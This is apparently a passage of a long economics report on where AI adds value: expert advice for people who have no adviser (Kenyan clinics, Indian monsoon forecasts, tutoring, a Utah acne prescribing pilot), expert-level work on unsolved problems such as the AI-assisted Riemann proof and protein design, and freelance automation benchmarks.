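The most direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT came out, the number of questions fell by about a quarter compared with similar sites where people had less reason or ability to use ChatGPT. Acemoglu and colleagues see this as a sign that shared knowledge is already declining. Kallel and El Louadi reply that programmers may be working through the same problems in private chats and company documents. That would make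 the answers harder for outsiders to find, but it wouldn't mean people had stopped learning.

The proposed remedies differ greatly in what people would have to give up. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), an MIT research centre's summary of the model, describes a temporary ban on AI agents that give personal advice, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. This would certainly harm everyone who needs good advice, to prevent a collapse that may never happen. Kallel and El Louadi consider it politically unworkable and would rather make it easier for people to share knowledge that others have checked, which in the model always leaves people better off.

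The benefit of sharing knowledge through AI also depends on how developers design the system. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI systems trained on local or specialised information reliably improve learning, but that replacing them with one global system makes learning worse in at least one area.

Companies could also pay experts for what they contribute. At the software company, agents earned bonuses for handling more chats and resolving more problems, but the best ones also supplied the examples that trained the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether companies should pay workers for those examples. Without such pay, a top agent has little reason to spend an extra ten minutes finding a better answer when the assistant has already suggested an adequate one.

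## Expert help for people who had none

Support agents and consultants can ask their colleagues for help, but many people have no expert to ask. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians for every 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If a patient would not have seen a doctor, it is fair to compare an AI system's advice with no advice. A system that is clearly worse than a doctor can still do that patient a lot of good, although bad advice can also leave the patient worse off than no advice would.

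### When a worse adviser is worth having

Suppose correct advice is worth $50 to a patient and wrong advice does $200 of harm, perhaps because the patient takes the wrong drug. A doctor is right 97% of the time and an AI system 90% of the time. Compared with getting no advice, the average patient gains

doctor: 0.97 × $50 − 0.03 × $200 = $42.50

AI: 0.90 × $50 − 0.10 × $200 = $25

A patient who uses the AI instead of a doctor loses $17.50 on average, before counting the doctor's fee, while a patient who had no doctor gains $25. If the AI were right only 80% of the time, the patient without a doctor would gain nothing on average, and at 75% would be better off ignoring it. The break-even accuracy is C ÷ (B + C), where B is the benefit of correct advice and C is the harm from wrong advice. If a mistake cost $450, the AI would have to be right 90% of the time to break even.

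C should include only harm that the advice adds. If an AI system misses a tumour that nobody would otherwise have found, the patient is no worse off, unless the reassurance stops them from travelling to a hospital.

The total effect also depends on who uses the tool. With these numbers, patients as a group benefit if fewer than about 59% of users would otherwise have seen a doctor.

Medical advice about chatbots often compares them with clinicians. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses recent research, including a randomised study of members of the public using chatbots for medical help. Ranji concludes that patients should not use public chatbots for a diagnosis or to decide how urgently they need care, and adds that clinicians still do better in real cases. That advice is sensible for someone who can phone a clinic but less helpful to someone who can't.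 The chatbot would still have to beat the break-even accuracy when that person uses it.

### Better decisions in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients see clinical officers, who have three-year diplomas and in Kenya often have no senior doctor to consult. Penda's AI Consult tool, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks an officer's notes during the visit and suggests changes to the diagnosis or treatment. Penda's patients already get care, so the tool adds only the missing second opinion. That could still matter a lot. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system.

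*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) examined 39,849 visits to Penda clinics and found that clinicians with the AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. These figures measure the quality of clinicians' decisions, which doesn't always match how patients fare.

Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial that measured patients' health. Between April and July 2025, they gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts reviewing the notes found that officers with the tool had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between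 officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Several things may explain why better decisions didn't clearly improve health. Treatment rarely failed in either group, which left little room to improve, and Penda already audited its care closely. Detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital stays would have taken more than 100,000 patients. Officers also ignored a lot of good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed fewer than one in five. In 72% of cases, the experts thought officers had made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice.

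An average over 14 days can also miss rare cases that matter a lot. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. Njeri credited the tool with helping to catch a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed, and said the child "would have just gone home" otherwise.

Running the model cost about four cents per patient. If the adjusted estimate of five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients is right, each avoided failure cost about $8 in computing. The true effect could also be zero, so the tool isn't a proven bargain, but at that price it doesn't have to help many people to be worth using.

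### Monsoon forecasts for farmers

Farmers who depend on the monsoon must decide what and how much to plant before they know when the rain will come. In 2025, the Indian government sent 38 million of them AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival, up to four weeks ahead. The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* says farmers had previously gone without this information. Agri Times (2026) reports that the forecasts combined two AI weather models with 125 years of rainfall records. According to *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026), they correctly predicted an unusual pause of several weeks in the monsoon's advance.

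An accurate forecast only helps farmers who can change their plans. *Long-range forecasts as climate adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that they do, from a trial of an earlier forecast that randomly divided 250 Indian villages into groups that received a forecast, insurance or neither. Farmers who learned that the season would be better than they had expected planted more, spent more on supplies and earned more, unless floods hit them. Those who learned it would be worse cut their cultivated land by nearly a quarter and bought about a third less fertiliser, according to Down To Earth's *How accurate long-range forecasts of monsoon onset can be climate adaptation tool*.

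The farmers who got bad news also earned less from their farms, but farm profit is a misleading measure of the forecast's value because planting less before a short season can be the right decision. These farmers also did more business outside farming. The amount farmers would pay for the forecast is a better measure. They valued it as highly as insurance that pays about 20% of average crop revenue when the monsoon is late.

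The case for the AI forecasts therefore rests on two findings from different places, that the forecasts were accurate and that farmers acted on an earlier forecast. Precision Development's *Monsoon onset forecast dissemination to farmers in India* describes a direct test, in which the nonprofit randomised part of the 2025 rollout and surveyed farmers about their decisions and crops.

Forecasting mistakes could be expensive. In *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*, the plant scientist Arun Shanker warns that if a forecast predicts rain too early, seedlings can die and farmers may have to sow again. Unlike a bad doctor, who harms one patient at a time, a bad forecast could mislead millions of farmers in the same week.

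### Who can use the advice

*Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team at Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial of an AI tutor with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce. Half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in about half their lessons for eight weeks, with two students sharing each device and a teacher leading the lesson. The others had ordinary lessons. Students in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Students gained a similar amount in a six-week trial of Microsoft's Copilot for English lessons in Nigeria.

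Google has an interest in the result, although an outside firm wrote and ran the tests. The ordinary classes had no tablets or computers for these lessons, so some of the gain may have come from students' excitement about the devices. An end-of-term test is closer to a real outcome than a rating of the tutor's explanations, but it doesn't show whether students remember the mathematics a year later.

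Stronger students gained more, with the benefit growing by 0.195 for each standard deviation by which a student started ahead. If that pattern holds across the range, a student who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06.

A smaller British trial tested whether AI could match human tutors. The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, found that students helped by an AI tutor solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those with only human tutors. The result is promising but far from settled, because the trial had only 165 students. A school with no tutors could still benefit from an AI tutor that did worse than human ones.

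Business advice produced a sharper divide between strong and weak users. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which half of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs could ask a GPT-4 business adviser questions over WhatsApp. The published version reports no clear average effect on revenue or profit. Businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the AI, while those that had been doing well may have done over 15% better.

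The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Suppose, for illustration, that six of the AI's ten suggestions would each raise weekly profit by $20 and the other four would each lower it by $30. An owner who picks one at random gains nothing on average. One who picks a good suggestion 80% of the time gains an average of $10 a week, and one who does so 40% of the time loses $10. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, Otis and co-authors likewise attribute the difference in results to the owners' judgement.

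The opposite happened in customer support, where the weakest agents gained most. The support assistant suggested a reply to a particular customer, whose response soon showed whether it had worked. A shop owner has to choose among broad suggestions and may wait months to see the effect. Better models should narrow the gap if they give fewer bad suggestions, since judgement matters less when nearly all the options are good. But an owner would still have to judge whether a suggestion suits the shop's location.

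### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing an AI service that may both replace some doctors' visits and reach people who wouldn't have seen a doctor. On October 5, 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne. Patients pay $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). They upload photos of their face and give some medical history, and the AI recommends a cream or another skin treatment. A doctor approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before it goes to the pharmacy. Doctors then review several hundred more after the AI issues them, and oversight loosens after that.

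According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla sends Utah monthly reports that include how many patients it has served and what outcomes it has observed. A patient count can't show how many of those patients would otherwise have seen a doctor.

Nolla could use a lottery to find out what its new patients would have done otherwise. Asking them would be less reliable, because people are poor judges of that, and statewide records of acne visits wouldn't help much, because a few hundred patients are too few to change the totals noticeably. Suppose 2,000 people apply and Nolla admits 1,000 at random. Over the next six months, 300 of the people who lost the lottery see a doctor about their acne, but only 50 of the winners do. The AI has then replaced about 250 visits and treated about 700 people who would have gone without. If demand is linear, the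 new treatment is worth more than the saving, because the new patients outnumber those who would have seen a doctor anyway by more than two to one. Photos taken at the end would show whether the winners' skin had improved more.

Even the visits that AI replaces could make room for additional care. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, hopes that dermatologists who see fewer routine acne cases will have more time for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Waiting times for other skin patients would show whether that happens, though the pilot would have to become much larger first.

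### What else people need

People who lack expert advice often lack other things too. In the Penda trial, fewer than a quarter of patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment, with or without the AI. Officers tested only about 5% of the patients they had identified as at risk of diabetes. Better diagnosis can't do much for people who never get the test or the medicine. Similarly, a forecast of a long season is little use to a farmer who can't get credit to buy more seed.

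The charity GiveDirectly gave 832 people in rural Rwanda about $1,000 each and access to a ChatGPT-based assistant on WhatsApp. They sent it 21,000 messages between November 2025 and April 2026, according to GiveDirectly's *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts*. They asked about market prices, children's coughs and conflicts with their spouses, often late at night when no clinic or office was open. Some had problems that people elsewhere might take to a legal aid office, which may be hours away in rural Rwanda.

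GiveDirectly measured how people used the assistant, but not whether their businesses grew or their disputes ended well. It plans to compare cash alone with cash plus the assistant, which should also help answer whether people would rather have the extra money. Legal and benefits advice would be easier to evaluate than most medical advice, because a claim for benefits ends in a payment or a refusal.

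The pilot also ran into practical problems. Many recipients had no smartphone before it began. The assistant's Kinyarwanda was often poor, voice messages were slow and unreliable, and its answers about local markets and services got worse the further people lived from the capital. These problems are worst for the people with the fewest alternatives, so a model may be far less useful to them than its accuracy in English suggests.

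People can trust AI too little or too much. Penda's clinical officers ignored many good warnings, whereas some Kenyan business owners acted on suggestions that hurt them. In Utah, doctors' trust in the regulators matters too. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to an earlier pilot that let Doctronic's AI renew existing prescriptions. The board had learned of the agreement only after it was made. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) called the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook". State officials say that members of the board helped develop the acne pilot.

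Liability is harder to get right. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's outputs cause. This gives the company a good reason to prevent mistakes. But in the example of the AI that is right 90% of the time, wrong advice does $20 of harm per patient on average. A company that charged $5 and paid for all that harm would lose $15 on each patient and shut down, even though patients without a doctor gain $25 each. Without any liability, the company might keep running a service that harms more than it helps. Judging the AI by a doctor's standard of care could also close a service that is better than what its users have now.

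### Whether search engines already did this

An AI adviser can be valuable even when much of what it tells people was already free on the web, because that information can be expensive to reach. About 85% of people in sub-Saharan Africa live within range of a mobile broadband signal, but only 37% use the internet, according to *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), which studied 469 teachers in Sierra Leone who could use an AI chatbot through a messaging app. The teachers used the chatbot more often than web search for help with teaching. It was also 87% cheaper, because a short text reply needs much less data than a web page.

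A search engine also leaves more of the work to the user than a chatbot does. A parent whose child coughs at night has to guess what to search for, read pages written for other people and decide which of them applies. A chatbot can do part of an expert's job by asking about the child's age and temperature before it answers, although the Kenyan experiment suggests that some people will still act on the wrong advice.

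Someone with a fast connection who is good at finding and judging information could already have found much of the same advice in half an hour. For that person, the chatbot mostly saves time, so it is wrong to compare it with having no service.

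## Expert-level work on problems that experts are too few to attempt

The patients and farmers without an adviser could in principle have got help from an expert elsewhere. Other problems stay unsolved because the few people who could attempt them are busy, or because nobody yet knows how to solve them. An AI system that does expert work could take on these problems without taking anyone's job, but it could also do easier work that people already do for a living.

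### Questions on a line

*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models both uses. The title refers to Amodei's picture of powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a data center".

In the model, every question is a point on a line from 0 to 1. People know the answer only to the question at the centre, and questions close to it tend to have similar answers. If the known point is an ordinary case of pneumonia, a case of pneumonia with mild asthma is nearby, and a case with symptoms that no doctor has seen together is far away.

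Routine workers, such as paralegals and junior doctors, extrapolate from what is known. An exact answer is worth 1, and an answer is worth less the further off it is. At distance d from the known point, a routine worker's answer is worth on average

1 − d/q

where q measures how much error people can tolerate. At distances beyond q, a guess would do more harm than good, so the worker leaves the question alone.

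Experts work out the exact answer from scratch, but the effort grows with the square of the distance. After subtracting it, an expert's answer is worth

1 − ηd²

where η measures how costly it is to create new knowledge. The same formula applies to AI experts, except that their η may be higher. With q at 0.25, and with η at 1 for human experts and 2 for AI, the answers are worth:

| Distance from what is known | Routine worker | AI expert | Human expert |
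|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

When human experts are scarce and there is no AI, a manager should assign them to the questions where they add the most over a routine worker. Here an expert adds 0.39 at distance 0.1, 0.94 at distance 0.25 and 0.75 at distance 0.5. The first experts therefore go to questions that are just too hard for routine workers, and the most distant questions are assigned experts only later.

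In the model, expert-level AI isn't scarce, so it can take all the questions that nobody was answering. Human experts then move to the most distant questions, where they have the biggest lead over AI. At first, firms leave routine workers' jobs as they are, but in the long run managers give AI every question that it answers better than a routine worker.

### Which gain is larger

The two gains are easiest to compare if there are no human experts at all. Suppose again that η is 2 for AI. Adding up the value of AI's answers on both sides of the known point gives

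gain from new answers = 2 × ∫ (1 − 2d²) dd, from d = q to d = 0.5

gain from replacing routine workers = 2 × ∫ (d/q − 2d²) dd, from d = 0 to d = q

The result depends heavily on q:

| | q = 0.25 | q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that went unanswered before AI | 50% | 20% |
| Gain from answering them | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Gain from replacing routine workers | 0.23 | 0.31 |

The two gains are equal when q is about 0.30, which means about 40% of questions went unanswered. So even in a model about geniuses, whether new answers are worth more than replacement depends on how many questions go unanswered now.

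The model leaves out wages, so the replacement gain in the table comes from AI giving better answers than routine workers did, not from savings. Including wages can favour new answers over replacement, because wages make some questions too expensive to answer. Suppose each routine answer costs 0.25 in wages, and the workers could earn as much elsewhere. With q at 0.25, replacement is still worth about 0.23, but the gain from new answers rises to 0.47. With q at 0.4, replacement is worth 0.34 and new answers 0.27, so replacement is still ahead, but by much less.

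Routine workers lose their jobs in both cases. In this model, AI never answers new questions without fully replacing routine workers, because it can answer questions beyond their reach only if η is below 1/q², and an AI that meets this condition also outperforms them at everything they do. The limit is 16 when q is 0.25 and 6.25 when q is 0.4. If q were 0.4 and AI had an η of 8, it would take the easiest questions from routine workers and answer no new ones.

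Real AI systems fit this pattern less neatly, because they can be excellent at one kind of hard problem and unreliable at an easy task, while the model has only one scale of difficulty. The model also treats every question as equally important, although some may go unanswered because few people care about them. On the other hand, it understates the value of research, because an expert's answer never becomes a new known point in the model, whereas one discovery often makes the questions around it easier.

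### Shortages inside a team

A shortage of experts can also hold back an organisation that has plenty of other staff. Suppose a software company's programmers can write 20 updates a month, but its only security specialist can review five. If an AI tool lets two of the programmers review code as well as the specialist does, the company can release 15 updates a month instead of five, even though nobody writes code any faster.

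In *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) model tools of this kind, which widen the range of tasks each worker can do. They find that productivity is especially sensitive to tasks that few workers do. Wage inequality depends more on how many workers are concentrated in a narrow set of tasks, so a tool that raises productivity can either increase or reduce inequality. In a second model, using AI requires its own expertise, and better AI raises productivity more when more workers have that expertise.

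Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, apply similar thinking to research. They divide it into four stages and multiply them together:

research productivity = α × β × γ × δ

For a team looking for a drug, α is the chance of finding a good question, such as which faulty protein to target. β measures how well the team combines existing ideas into a possible treatment, γ is the chance that a particular molecule passes its test, and δ is the number of tests each scientist can run.

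Because the stages multiply together, better designs raise output even if testing stays just as slow, since fewer tests fail. But γ, the probability that a molecule passes, can't exceed one. If one molecule in four passes now, perfect designs would raise output fourfold. To raise it further, AI would have to improve another stage.

They expect AI to help most with design. They list three conditions for success, which they name after Hassabis, who proposed them: too many possibilities to try them all, a clear measure of success, and enough real or simulated data to train on. In March 2026, they thought forming new ideas would still depend on human judgement, but work in mathematics has since given them reason to doubt that.

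### Proofs that nobody could write

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

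The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for this proof, but nobody could do the work. The same was true of the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the institute's prize problems, which concerns the equations for the motion of fluids. OpenAI announced a solution in September (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026), and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one in November. These results are pure capability expansion because they don't reduce anyone's wage bill.

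It is harder to say what they are worth. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems are now certain. That matters a great deal in mathematics but won't make anything cheaper next year. The methods in the proof may turn out to be more useful than the result, but people have to understand them first, and Alpöge did not release an ordinary paper explaining them. According to Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), a 76,000-line version followed on November 25. It is far shorter but still very long for a person to read.

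A different project by Anthropic was closer to replacement. Claude translated the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, which people had expected to take years (Udinmwen, 2026, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*). The theorem already had a proof, and mathematicians would probably have translated it eventually, so much of the gain is time saved.

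OpenAI's release on October 6 is a better test of whether AI can take on problems that experts are too few to attempt. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* that the release contained solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

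Hardly anyone would have hired a mathematician to solve these particular problems. Universities pay mathematicians a salary and mostly let them choose what to work on, so solving one of these would have taken time from another problem. Most of the 372 results are therefore new output, but not necessarily valuable, since a problem can stay open for decades simply because few people need the answer.

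AI can also produce results that nobody asked for. When Anthropic staff earlier asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, it failed but proved something else about the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. Two of the company's mathematicians then had to examine the result and determine how it related to earlier research.

### Security proofs for free software

Programmers can also prove that software has no errors of a certain kind, but this used to be so slow that few companies tried it. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude write machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found.

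The properties proved for these 123 libraries can be much narrower than those proved for seL4. For one library, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. But a specialist would still have needed a long time to prove such properties by hand, and for most of these libraries nobody was likely to pay for it.

That affects how to value the proofs. Suppose a proof would take a specialist six months and cost $100,000, but would be worth only $30,000 in total to the library's users, so nobody commissions it. If AI then writes the proof for $1,000, the gain is $29,000, not $99,000 in saved expert labour, because nobody would have paid for that labour.

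An expert's fee can also understate the value of AI's work. Suppose the proof saves 10,000 companies $30 each, or $300,000 in total. It would be worth the specialist's fee, but no single company has a reason to pay it, because the library is free and the others would benefit without contributing. AI's proof then adds $299,000 of value, three times the labour cost. The expert's fee is therefore a poor measure of new output in both cases.

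### Proteins and drugs

AI changed biology before it changed mathematics. Working out a protein's shape used to take months or years of laboratory work, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*. In July 2021, Google DeepMind published the shapes of hundreds of thousands of proteins, as predicted by its AlphaFold2 program. AlphaFold2 saved laboratories money on the shapes they needed most, which they were already paying to find, but no one would have paid for hundreds of thousands at the old cost.

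OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed signs of binding to five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026).

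The protein work is less clearly new output than the mathematics. Biologists already design proteins with specialised AI models, and OpenAI used such models to help supply sequences and choose candidates. A laboratory gets something new if it has no expert to run those models, or has a target that nobody had time for, but it only saves money if it would otherwise have paid an expert. With a hit rate of 11%, even perfect designs would produce only about nine times as many binding proteins from the same number of tests.

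A protein that binds to its target must still go through clinical trials before it can become a medicine. These trials take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug, according to *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026). Oettl argues that AI has moved the bottleneck in drug discovery from design to testing. If finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes ten, an AI that finds drugs instantly shortens the whole process by only 29%.

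Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, is an early example. Insilico Medicine found it with AI and gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial on September 9, 2026, according to its announcement that month, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...*. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. Until then, only trial participants can benefit from it. Drug companies were already paying researchers to look for lung-scarring treatments, so the drug's extra value depends on how much better it is than what they would have found, or how much sooner it arrives.

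AI can still be useful for drug discovery when trials are slow, because slow trials make better candidates more valuable even though they make additional candidates less so. Suppose a company can afford ten trials and one succeeds. If AI chose molecules well enough for two to succeed, ten trials would produce twice as many drugs. Rentosertib's trial will provide one piece of evidence about whether AI can choose that well, but it would take many trials to know.

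### How much faster research could get

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) gives the most detailed account of these limits. (A different Jones wrote about weak links with Tonetti.) In this model, the pace of research depends on how many research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks slow research down.

Jones mostly assumes that the tasks combine as a harmonic mean, an average in which the smallest numbers count most. The harmonic mean of one and infinity is two, while their ordinary average is infinite. So if AI became infinitely good at half the tasks, and researchers did the other half at the same rate as before, research would go only twice as fast.

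Researchers would not carry on as before, because they could spend the money they saved on the remaining tasks. If those tasks used to take half the budget, they would now get twice as much money, which would double progress again. More generally,

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ f²

where f is the share of the present research budget that goes to tasks AI doesn't take over or perfect. Jones assumes that two-thirds of spending goes on researchers and one-third on machines and other inputs, which gives these limits:

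| What becomes infinitely productive | Greatest speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of machine tasks | 1.44 times |
| All machine tasks | 2.25 times |
| All machine tasks and a quarter of researchers' tasks | 4 times |
| All machine tasks and half of researchers' tasks | 9 times |
| All machine tasks and 90% of researchers' tasks | 225 times |

The last three rows are generous because they assume that microscopes and particle accelerators become infinitely productive too. If AI can't improve half of the machine tasks, the 225 in the last row falls to about 18.

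The table also blurs the distinction between replacing workers and producing new output. Better tools that leave researchers' own tasks alone can at most slightly more than double the pace of research. The huge gains come only when AI takes over most of what researchers do. Automating that work within a laboratory gives society more discoveries, and the same research budget could then pay for cures that nobody would otherwise have found.

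How much to trust these numbers depends on how strong the bottlenecks are. The best evidence is a study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found that in the typical field, team members' contributions combine in roughly a harmonic mean. But they measured how people combine with each other, not with machines, so the result may not carry over to AI.

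In a 2026 talk, *AI in Research & Development*, Jones also argues from experience, pointing out that statistical software can do in seconds a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economists don't seem to understand the economy ten times faster than they used to. Similarly, AlphaFold was a great achievement but won't make the discovery of cancer drugs ten times faster, because so many experiments come after it. These comparisons are persuasive, though, as Jones admits, nobody has a good measure of progress in economics.

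The limits should be much looser in some fields than in others. Jones expected very capable AI to speed up pure mathematics and software enormously, because thinking makes up nearly all of the work, but to speed up drug development only modestly. The results of 2026 fit that prediction well. Oettl gives a similar reason for AI's rapid progress in software, where a program can run its own tests thousands of times without any lab work. In chip design, AI has cut circuit layout from months to hours, but someone still has to manufacture and test the chips.

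Even a modest increase in productivity growth would be worth a lot if it lasted. Jones calculates that if productivity grew by 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's level rather than about 15 times.

### Checking the results

Mathematicians checked the Riemann proof quickly. On the day Alpöge released it, Sutherland compiled all 175,187 of its modules without errors, and one independent program checked the full proof in under 28 minutes (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

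Computers did most of this, but they can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one people care about. Experts had already vetted a statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's main library, so the checkers only had to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. For a new theorem, someone who understands the subject has to check that the code states it correctly.

Most research has nothing like Lean. Even among OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, only about 45% came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts after a day because of a sign error. If an expert needed 20 hours to check each of the roughly 400 manuscripts without such code, checking them all would take about 8,000 hours, or four years of full-time work. Reviewing would then become the task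 with too few experts, and a mathematician might do more good by checking AI's proofs than by writing new ones.

Journals already face a milder version of this problem. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl cite a study that found scientists who adopted AI writing tools posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the archive. The tools also improve the prose of weak papers, so editors have a harder time spotting them by their writing. Some editors may rely on the author's reputation instead, which would hurt unknown scientists with good results.

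Blekhman notes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that journals can take months to find willing reviewers, and that revisions can take years. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project's time, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. This argument holds for an assistant that only reads and suggests hypotheses, but it applies less well to an AI that also analyses the data and writes the paper, or to mathematics, where AI can do the whole project.

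### Putting discoveries to use

After a discovery has been checked, people still have to adopt it. A security proof protects only the companies that install the version of the library it covers, and it may stop applying when a programmer changes the code. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, argues that ideas will still face such barriers no matter how many AI researchers produce them. Agrawal and Gans expect society to adapt too slowly to a coming "genius supply shock" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2026). They recommend policies that let companies and regulators learn by experimenting.

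Slow adoption affects new output more than it affects replacement. A company that replaces a worker already has a use for the output and a budget for it, while a new material starts with neither. DeepMind's GNoME program predicted about ten times as many stable materials as were known before, but each prediction is worth nothing until someone makes the material, finds a use for it and persuades a manufacturer to switch.

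Some evidence also suggests that scientists don't use AI on the questions that most need it. In a study of 41 million natural science papers, which Agrawal, McHale and Oettl discuss, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Some of that gap probably exists because ambitious scientists adopt new tools first. But the research that used AI covered about a 5% narrower range of topics, and the papers that built on it engaged with one another 22% less.

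In *Genius on Demand*, a manager sends AI to the distant questions that nobody is answering. Real scientists choose their own questions, and they may prefer popular ones with plenty of data, where AI works best and a paper is most likely to succeed. The study covers papers only up to 2024, so it can't show whether newer models, which need less data about each problem, will change which questions scientists choose.

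## What firms have gained from replacing workers and from producing more

A company can replace a worker outright only if AI can finish whole pieces of work to a standard customers accept. In October 2025, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, which tests how often AI can do this.

### Freelance projects done by AI

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* consists of 240 projects that freelancers on Upwork had already completed. In one, a client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. In another, a tree-care company wants a one-minute animated advertisement to go with a recorded voiceover. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours.

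The AI gets the client's instructions and files and must produce finished work. Three reviewers compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

At first, the best system passed 2.5% of the 240 projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3%, according to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

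Better models account for only part of the rise up to July. In the first tests, each system could spend $30 on computing per project, while Fable 5 could spend up to $150 and work for 24 hours. A second AI agent also criticised each draft and sent it back for changes. A company trying to replace a freelancer could do the same, so the higher score is more realistic, but it costs more to achieve.

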